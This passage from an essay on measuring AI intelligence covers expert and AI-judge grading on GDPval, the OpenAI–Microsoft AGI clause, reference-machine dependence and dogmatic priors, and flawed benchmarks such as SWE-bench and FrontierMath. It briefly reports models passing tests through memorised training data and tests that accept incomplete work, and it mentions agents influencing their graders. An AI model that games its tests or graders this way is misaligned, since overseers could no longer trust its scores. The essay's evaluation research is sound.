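Experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, which is moderate, since two people picking winners by coin toss would agree half the time. The researchers also gave other experts some of the work GPT-5 had lost with, and about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

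The blinding was imperfect too. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have guessed which model produced the work.

Asking experts only which piece is better also lets each of them decide how much presentation matters. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions. An accountant who cares mostly about correct figures and one who cares about a readable spreadsheet could rank the two models differently without either being wrong.

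In the original results of September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. In the updated results the team presented at a 2026 conference, the best model reached roughly 74 per cent. OpenAI's own figures, in *Introducing GPT-5.5*, are 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Because every tie counts as a success, a score of 50 per cent is slightly easier to reach than the level of a human professional. If a model exactly as good as the experts won 40 per cent of comparisons, lost 40 per cent and tied 20 per cent, it would score 60 per cent. A score of 84.9 per cent still means losing only about 15 per cent of comparisons, which is a strong result however the rest divide into wins and ties.

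OpenAI did not give a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls the omission odd, since OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* makes a similar complaint but adds that a high score wouldn't have proved Astra was an AGI, because GDPval consists of single tasks, not whole jobs that last for months.

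### Replacing the experts with a model

Because expert grading is expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to do it. The model agreed with the human experts 66 per cent of the time, only a little less often than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers still recommend human graders.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, relies on an AI judge for its main results. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared each system's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. To check the judge, the researchers compared its decisions with those of human experts on 32 pieces of work by one model, GLM 5.2. The decisions matched in 23 cases, or 72 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 55 to 84 per cent.

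An AI judge costs little to run, and testers can keep an exact copy of it, so the panel can stay as it was before the agent could influence it. But "Gemini prefers this report" and "accountants prefer this report" are different restated tasks. The first can replace the second only to the extent that the two judges agree, and testers need human experts to measure that agreement.

### A panel to decide whether AGI has arrived

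For a few months, a large commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft appears to have depended on a named panel. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would end or change once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

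*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in this arrangement. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Accountants can count profits without judging a system's intelligence. But a company could make that much money from a system nobody would call generally intelligent, or develop AGI and give it away.

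In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Using a panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. The companies could disagree about whether a system was an AGI and still agree about what the panel had decided. However, the announcement didn't name the experts or describe how they would decide. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

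The arrangement seems to have ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to confirm this at the launch of Astra in September. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

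According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Users' opinions can't give a checkable result without a fixed set of users, a set question and a rule for combining their answers.

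## Can the tasks be chosen and weighted without human judgement?

Somebody has to decide which tasks belong in a measure of general intelligence and how much each one counts, even if anyone can check the result of every task, whether it is a valid proof, a win at chess or the average of five editors' marks. If one program is better at proofs and another at stories, people can agree about every result and still disagree about which program is more intelligent.

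Including all tasks and counting them equally avoids favouring any of them, but it gives every agent the same score.

### Counting every task equally

Suppose a lamp flashes three times, each time red or green, and an agent sees the first two flashes and guesses the third. Each of the eight possible sequences is a task. An agent that always expects the third flash to repeat the second is right in four of them (RRR, GGG, GRR and RGG), and an agent that always expects a change is right in the other four. No rule can do better, because each pair of opening flashes is followed by red in one sequence and green in another.

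The agents' scores differ only if some sequences count more than others. The table shows their scores when two sequences are weighted 1/4 each and the other six 1/12 each.

| Weighting | Expects a repeat | Expects a change |
|---|---|---|
| All eight sequences equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Extra weight on RRR and GGG | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Extra weight on RGR and GRG | 1/3 | 2/3 |

This is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997, for methods that search for the best of many options and never check the same option twice.

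Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simpler environments more weight. This seems sensible because our world has many simple regularities, and agents that look for them tend to do well. But we know this from experience, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the second row of the table to the third. Which environments count as simple also depends on the reference machine.

### Changing the reference machine

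Something that takes a single command in one programming language may take a page of code in another. For example, a waltz might take only a few symbols to describe in a language designed for musicians but a long program in one designed for chess players. The opposite would be true of a chessboard.

The earlier example with three environments shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. Agent A led agent B by 0.278 to 0.253 when the environments had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Suppose another reference machine describes the same environments in 5, 3 and 2 bits.

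| Complexity on the new machine | Weight | Value for A | A's value × weight | Value for B | B's value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Total | | | 0.103 | | 0.341 |

B now has more than three times A's score, although both agents behave exactly as they did before.

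A well-known result called the invariance theorem may seem to rule this out. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

A fixed program can translate any program for one machine into a program for the other, so changing machines lengthens the shortest description of *x* by at most the length of the translator. If that description is a billion bits long, a thousand-bit translator makes almost no difference.

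But universal intelligence weights each environment by 2^(−K), so a change of *c* bits in an environment's complexity multiplies or divides its weight by 2^c. In the example, the complexities change by at most 3 bits, which can change a weight eightfold. A change of 20 bits would change it about a million-fold. The environments with the most weight have the shortest programs, for which a few extra bits matter most.

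### Why predictors recover and agents may not

The choice of machine does less harm if the only task is prediction. Ray Solomonoff devised a method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by favouring continuations with short programs. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) contrasts "natural" reference machines with "gruesome" ones. A string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones on a natural machine but more complex on a gruesome one, so with a gruesome machine the method may predict a one after a row of zeros.

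If zeros keep coming, though, the method eventually predicts them on either machine. For any sequence that a deterministic program can produce, the number of wrong predictions has a limit that depends on the sequence's complexity. A bad machine therefore causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Neth points out that computers can only approximate the method, and that these approximations don't always converge with one another. Even so, a predictor keeps receiving evidence that could correct its predictions.

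An agent that chooses its own actions may never receive that evidence. Someone convinced that a harmless mushroom is deadly won't eat it, so they won't find out that it's harmless.

### A threat that the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to prove that there is no invariance theorem for universal intelligence, a measure Hutter helped devise.

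They use a version of the measure that covers a slightly wider class of environments, keeps each reward between 0 and 1, and discounts later rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *universal prior* is any set of positive weights, one for each environment, that add up to at most 1. Each universal prior defines a mixture of all the environments, and a policy's intelligence is its expected reward in that mixture.

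Their theorem applies to any policy π that a computer can carry out, any universal prior, and any number ε above zero. For each such combination, there is another universal prior under which π's next action is the only best action, as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's expected future reward under the original prior is above ε.

Suppose π is the policy of always pressing the left button, and ε is 0.01. The proof then works like this:

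1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent presses left. If the agent ever presses anything else, its reward is 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
2. Create a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and gives the original mixture a weight of ε/2, or 0.005. Every environment still has some weight, so the new prior is universal.
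3. Let the agent press left for a while. The threatening environment and the original mixture predict exactly the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can make the threat seem less likely. Its probability stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent.
4. Compare the agent's options. If it presses another button, it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because there is only about a 1 per cent chance that it won't go to hell. If it keeps pressing left, it expects more than 0.01. Pressing left is therefore better.

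Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. The agent keeps pressing left unless it comes to expect almost no reward from doing so, even if the right button would give the maximum reward forever.

The choice of reference machine affects AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a terrible policy for as long as the rewards matter much, which can bring its score on the original measure as close to the minimum as we like.

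It is even easier to keep AIXI as it is and choose weights that make it score badly. Once we know AIXI's first action, we can give 99 per cent of the weight to an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99, however foolishly it behaves afterwards.

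Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". The subjectivity comes from choosing the reference machine, not from judging an agent's performance. Once the machine is fixed, each agent's score is a mathematical fact, but the definition allows any universal machine, and the choice can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom.

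### Choosing a natural machine

No one would choose a machine designed to send AIXI to hell, and Leike and Hutter themselves call such machines unnatural. Choosing a natural machine instead would exclude the most absurd rankings, just as nearly everyone excludes 58 as the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. But that choice relies on shared judgement unless somebody can define "natural".

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural universal machines without human judgement. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he gave each machine a probability of simulating each other machine, based on the length of the translator it would need. If a long random walk between machines using these probabilities settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each one, the most visited machines would have a good claim to be natural. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists.

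Another approach is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. This limits how far anyone can rig the weights, but somebody has to choose the standard machine. The limit on translator length would also have to be quite strict to exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, programs for the original machine need only a handful of extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it can also be short if the policy is as simple as "always press left".

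Researchers could instead agree on a standard reference machine by convention, as they agreed on the metre. Legg and Veness in effect did this for their own test when they chose the programming language BF. A convention makes scores reproducible, but changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is ranked as more intelligent, whereas changing the unit of length never changes which of two rods is longer.

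### Weighting by what actually happens

Weights could also come from observation. In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure called *pragmatic general intelligence*, which replaces the universal weights with a probability distribution over environments and goals. The distribution can reflect the situations a particular kind of agent is likely to face. For example, a test for household robots could give far more weight to environments with stairs than to environments without gravity.

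Weighting tasks by how often they occur in the real world makes the weights partly a matter of fact, since one can count, for instance, how often robots encounter stairs. It also fits the practical reason for wanting an intelligent machine, which is usually to do something in that world.

Weighting tasks by how common they are requires choosing a population and a unit. Suppose a translator spends seven hours of her day translating a contract and one hour answering 40 emails. If we count hours, translation gets seven-eighths of the weight. If we count tasks, it gets 1/41. We also have to decide whether to count the days of translators, nurses or even other animals, such as octopuses, and whether rare tasks such as discovering a vaccine should get more weight than their frequency suggests. After somebody makes these choices, the weights can be calculated without further judgement, but the facts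 don't determine which choices to make.

### Letting the environments vote

We could try to avoid the trouble with weights by comparing agents without them. One agent is clearly better than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This rule can't rank the agents in the toy example, because A does better in one environment and B does better in the other two.

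Leike and Hutter prove that the rule never gives an answer if we include all computable environments. Take any two agents that behave differently, and find a situation in which they choose different actions. Some program describes an environment that leads up to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever after one agent's choice and 0 forever after the other's. So any agent, however stupid, beats any given rival in some environment.

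In 2019, the mathematician Samuel Alexander suggested treating the comparison as an election in which the environments vote. Each one votes for the agent that earns more reward there. A simple majority won't do, partly because it can produce the cycles of Condorcet's paradox. Alexander instead used a mathematical object called an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which groups of environments are large enough to decide the result. It follows these rules:

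- The group of all environments is decisive, and the empty group isn't.
- If a group is decisive, so is any larger group that contains it.
- If two groups are decisive, so is the group of environments they have in common.
- For any group, either that group or the group of all the other environments is decisive.

These rules prevent cycles in the ranking. If the set of environments where X outperforms Y is decisive, and so is the set where Y outperforms Z, then the set of environments common to both is also decisive. X outperforms Z in all of those environments, so X ranks above Z.

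The method needs no numerical weights, but somebody has to choose the ultrafilter. With a finite number of environments, every ultrafilter is a dictatorship, in which one environment determines every comparison. In the toy example, A wins if the first environment is the dictator, and B wins if either of the others is.

With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters without a dictator, but the proof that they exist uses a form of the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct one. Many such ultrafilters exist, and they can rank the same two agents differently. No finite group of environments is decisive under any of them, so no test that anyone could finish would settle which agent had won. Alexander's method is useful for proving what a consistent ranking would have to look like, but not for choosing which ranking to use.

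### Replacing weights with difficulty

A more practical proposal is to measure how hard a task an agent can do and how consistently it succeeds at easier ones. Testers arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the agent's success rate at each level. The area under the curve is the agent's *capability*. Its *generality* is higher the more closely the curve resembles a step, where the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one.

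Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, because 1 × 5 = 0.5 × 10. The measure of how far a curve is from a step, called its *spread*, is 0 for the first agent. For an agent with the same success rate *c* at every difficulty up to *q*, the formula is

spread = q × √(c(1 − c))

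which gives 10 × √0.25 = 5 for the second agent. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so the second agent has a generality of 0.2, and the first has infinite generality.

The method measures capability and generality separately, whereas a single total combines them. When researchers applied it to letter-series puzzles, two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. The programs solved some hard series that fitted their approach but missed easy ones that didn't. Adding a hundred more copies of these programs to the study wouldn't change anyone else's score, as long as the difficulty ratings don't depend on participants' performance. The number of puzzles at each difficulty level doesn't directly affect the score either, because the method first averages the results within each level.

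The testers still need a scale of difficulty, and different scales can favour different agents. In one comparison, 419 programs classified 150 iris flowers by species. One scale rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the most capable program on that scale was a neural network. Another scale rated difficulty by the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most capable program was then a linear discriminant, a much older and simpler statistical method. The most general program also differed between the two scales.

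For letter series, the researchers based difficulty on Levin's measure of complexity, which also depends on a reference machine. Someone still has to decide which puzzles represent each level of difficulty. If every task at difficulty 7 is a word puzzle, an agent that can't read will appear to have a gap there, but the gap might not show if the tasks are mazes.

### Preferring weak rules to short programs

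In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) tries to avoid Kolmogorov complexity. He objects that AIXI can't be computed and that its performance is subjective, for the reasons Leike and Hutter gave. He defines an artificial general intelligence as an agent that forms the rules most likely to work in situations it hasn't met.

AIXI favours the shortest program that fits its experience. Bennett's agent favours the *weakest* set of rules, the one compatible with the most statements about the world. Suppose a cook has accepted several ripe tomatoes and rejected some green ones. "Accept ripe tomatoes" and "accept anything ripe" both fit these choices. The second rule is weaker because it also allows for ripe pears, and Bennett's agent would prefer it even if it took longer to write down.

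Bennett's proof relies on counting possible tasks. Suppose ten further decisions might be correct in a larger task, and a rule allows three of them. By his formula, the rule works in 2³ of the 2¹⁰ possible larger tasks, or about 0.8 per cent. A weaker rule that allows five works in 2⁵, or about 3 per cent. The weakest rule is therefore the most likely to work in a larger task.

The proof assumes that every task the agent's language can express is equally likely, which Bennett justifies by saying that a task is arbitrary. It also assumes a fixed, finite vocabulary of facts that the agent's hardware can register. A computer can therefore do the counting, but changing the vocabulary can change which statement is weaker.

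For example, suppose a robot can register three facts: that something is a ball, that it is a box, and that it is bouncing. Nothing is both a ball and a box, and only balls bounce. "Ball" then appears in two possible statements ("ball" and "ball, bouncing") and "box" appears in one, so "ball" is weaker. If an engineer adds sensors that detect whether a box is open and whether it is full, "box" appears in four statements: by itself, with "open", with "full", and with both. "Box" is now weaker than "ball", although nothing about balls or boxes has changed. Bennett removes the reference machine, but his measure depends on the choice of vocabulary in a similar way. His approach has the best claim to objectivity when the hardware is already fixed. It is less useful for comparing a robot with an octopus, because the two register different facts.

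### Whether there is any general task

Some critics conclude that searching for the right weights is a mistake. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that there is no such thing as a general task, and therefore no ability to do tasks in general. In their view, a weighted set of tasks defines one particular task, getting a high score on that set. They apply this argument to IQ tests, collections of AI benchmarks, and Legg and Hutter's infinite sum.

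Their deeper claim is that intelligence, including the ability to navigate, belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who can eventually reach a museum in Manhattan because the street grid limits how lost he can get, while a man with the same condition who loses his phone in the woods can't find his way back to his car.

They also compare Fred, a prehistoric master of stone tools, with George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort and would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but a test based on the skills needed in Fred's world would favour Fred. Raising both in George's world wouldn't settle the matter, because Fred's success depended on traits that suited his own time, such as being willing to obey a master for years.

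Barack and Jaegle accept that people can compare agents after fixing the tasks, the context and the weights, but deny that the result ranks the agents in general. For example, suppose one agent scores 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both. The agents tie if the tasks have equal weight, and any other weighting puts one of them ahead.

Every total depends on its weights, but this matters more in some comparisons than in others. A price index also depends on which goods are in the basket. If the price of everything rises, every basket will show inflation. The choice of basket can change that result only when some prices rise and others fall. Similarly, if one agent does better than another at every task that anyone would seriously propose, we don't need to agree on weights to say which is more intelligent. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well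 on others, so the choice of test often matters less when comparing people than when comparing two programs with opposite strengths. The weights matter most when comparing very different kinds of mind, as Legg and Hutter wanted to do.

### Whether the choice is political

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choosing tasks also means choosing values. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, meaning that, like health, it both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means saying that it is good in some way, so a definition of intelligence has to include some view about what is good.

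Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find views about which tasks matter in many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work, so unpaid care counts for little. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while acknowledging that they were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that this treats arithmetic as less important than translation without explaining why.

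Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such values a flaw. They want researchers to state these values openly and to let more people help choose them, partly because the choice affects which machines companies build.

This is convincing for definitions meant to guide investment or policy, since a test that leaves out nursing may encourage people to build machines that can't nurse. It is less convincing for universal intelligence, because choosing one programming language over another as the reference machine is arbitrary but usually doesn't express a view about how people should live. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that Legg and Hutter count only success at given goals, so an agent gets no credit for questioning whether a goal is worth pursuing. Whether to give such credit is also a decision about what to measure, and people have to make it whichever reference machine they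 use.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Two well-known AI researchers argued about this publicly in December 2025. Yann LeCun said in a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that humans are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that a brain is general in the same sense as a universal computer, because it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess, and much of modern civilisation, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

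LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations. His example was the optic nerve, which has roughly one million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting those signals into "yes" and "no". A brain has far too few connections to carry out more than a tiny fraction of them.

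The calculation is sound, but it counts every way of sorting the signals equally, as in the first row of the lamp table. Almost all of these ways follow no pattern and can only be described by listing the answer for every signal. By that standard, nothing that fits in the universe is general. The human share is much larger if simple patterns, or patterns that occur in daylight on Earth, count for more. Hassabis gets his answer by ignoring limits on time and memory, and without those limits a very slow learner is as general as a fast one.

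LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in a 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They propose replacing AGI as a goal with a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. The new goal drops the word "general", but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

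## Does a written success criterion capture the task?

Once people agree which tasks are important, someone has to write down what counts as success at each. A computer can then apply that criterion without human judgement, but the criterion may still miss the purpose of the task. For example, if a library gives a prize for reading the most books over the summer, it can count the books accurately, but a child can win by choosing very thin ones.

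Strictly speaking, a success criterion can't fail to capture its own task, because it is part of that task. The child succeeded at the task the library set, but the librarians had intended a different one, getting children to read. Universal intelligence mostly avoids this problem, because nobody intended a particular task for most of its environments. But a test made of tasks that people care about, such as proving theorems or fixing software, is useful only if the written tasks are close to the intended ones.

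### What a proof checker checks

The best case for scoring without a judge is a mathematical proof that a computer can check, partly because human judges can struggle with proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* cites Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at a leading journal couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

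The best-known program for checking proofs today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, a mathematical statement corresponds to a type of object, and a proof is a program that builds an object of that type. Checking the proof is much like checking that a program meant to return a date doesn't return a name.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2a and 2b, add them, and rewrite the result as 2(a + b), which is even by definition. Lean checks that the definitions and the rules of arithmetic allow each step. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, whether it is elegant, or whether anyone understands it.

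But somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean first. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the translator forgets the word "positive", a program could disprove the formal statement in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the disproof wouldn't show that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

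Most mistakes are harder to see than this one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a test from 68 mathematical problems whose solutions Lean can check. An existing collection had formal versions of 50 of them, and Epoch used an AI system to translate the other 18. The translations passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

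Even so, a checker greatly reduces how much people have to judge. Hales's referees had to follow the whole argument, whereas someone who trusts Lean only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version.

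The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean, which are the majority. Readers still have to check those themselves, as Hales's referees did.

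A Lean proof doesn't by itself show that the paper released with it is correct. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is enough if the task was to solve the problem and the formal statement is right, but not if the task was to write a correct paper.

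Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A colleague of another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. In a lecture three days after the release, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it blindly now harms mathematics.

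A verified proof is still valid, but "produce a proof that Lean accepts" is a narrower task than "do good mathematics". Lean can check a proof without human judgement, but Buzzard is making a human judgement when he says what is relevant.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, the equivalent of the proof checker is a test, a short program that runs code and compares the result with the right answer. One task in a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text and treats each emoji as a single character. One test gives the function tulip, pizza and hand emojis and checks that requesting the second character returns the pizza.

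The study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), compared tests like these with human review of the same code. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, or 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, without showing it the tests.

The model's code passed all the tests in 38 per cent of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of the attempts and judged that the project couldn't use the code from any of them without substantial further work, including the four that had passed the tests. One of those four didn't do the job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had problems such as bad formatting. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these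 four, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four pieces of code is a tiny sample, and the reviewers were METR's own staff rather than the projects' maintainers. The two projects also have very high standards because hundreds of people contribute to them. Someone who wants a script to rename her holiday photos may not care about the documentation, so code that passes the tests could be all she needs, even though the maintainers would consider it unfinished.

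METR fixed some of these weaknesses in a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that companies often used to compare models. Each problem is a real report of a fault or a missing feature in an open-source project. The model is given the report and the code, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the change fixes the problem, and others check that nothing else has broken.

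METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes by five models, covering 95 problems. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change, meaning add it to the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the changes written by humans. This may be partly because the reviews weren't fully realistic, since the problems were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. METR adjusted for the low acceptance rate by treating 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model whose changes were accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50. The models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not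 have been merged.

The maintainers gave several kinds of reason for rejecting code that had passed. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which another programmer could confirm. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. These last objections are closer to matters of taste, although a project that hundreds of people share has good reason to want a consistent style.

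METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after hearing the maintainers' objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models might do better. The result is mainly evidence about how to read the scores, since a model that passes 60 per cent of the tests hasn't necessarily done 60 per cent of the work to the maintainers' satisfaction.

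### Tests that reject good work

A criterion can also be too strict. SWE-bench had this flaw from the start, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers for each. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of the remaining problems were faulty too.

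OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Its more detailed breakdown is slightly looser, because it includes faults in the descriptions of the problems:

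- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem and called the function something else would fail.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
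- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. METR's maintainers also looked at some changes that the tests had rejected, and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject correct work, while METR's maintainers examined particular failed attempts, which could be wrong even if the tests were unfair.

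Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 and other models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. A model can't deduce an arbitrary name that the problem description leaves out, but it can remember the name from training, so solving such a problem is better evidence of memory than of programming ability.

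OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of those to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks overall are broken.

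The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken ones. This is possible because some tests accepted incomplete work. The engineers considered this the most common fault, affecting 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the AI agents and the researcher put it at 4.1 per cent. The faults don't all lower scores, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a score of 80.3.

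### Wrong answers in the answer key

Errors might be less common in mathematics, where problems have definite answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, typically a number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct.

Epoch AI announced on 12 June in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that a new version of the benchmark had addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The review began with an AI-assisted search for errors. In May, Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this search had flagged about a third of the problems as having fatal errors, which people still had to check.

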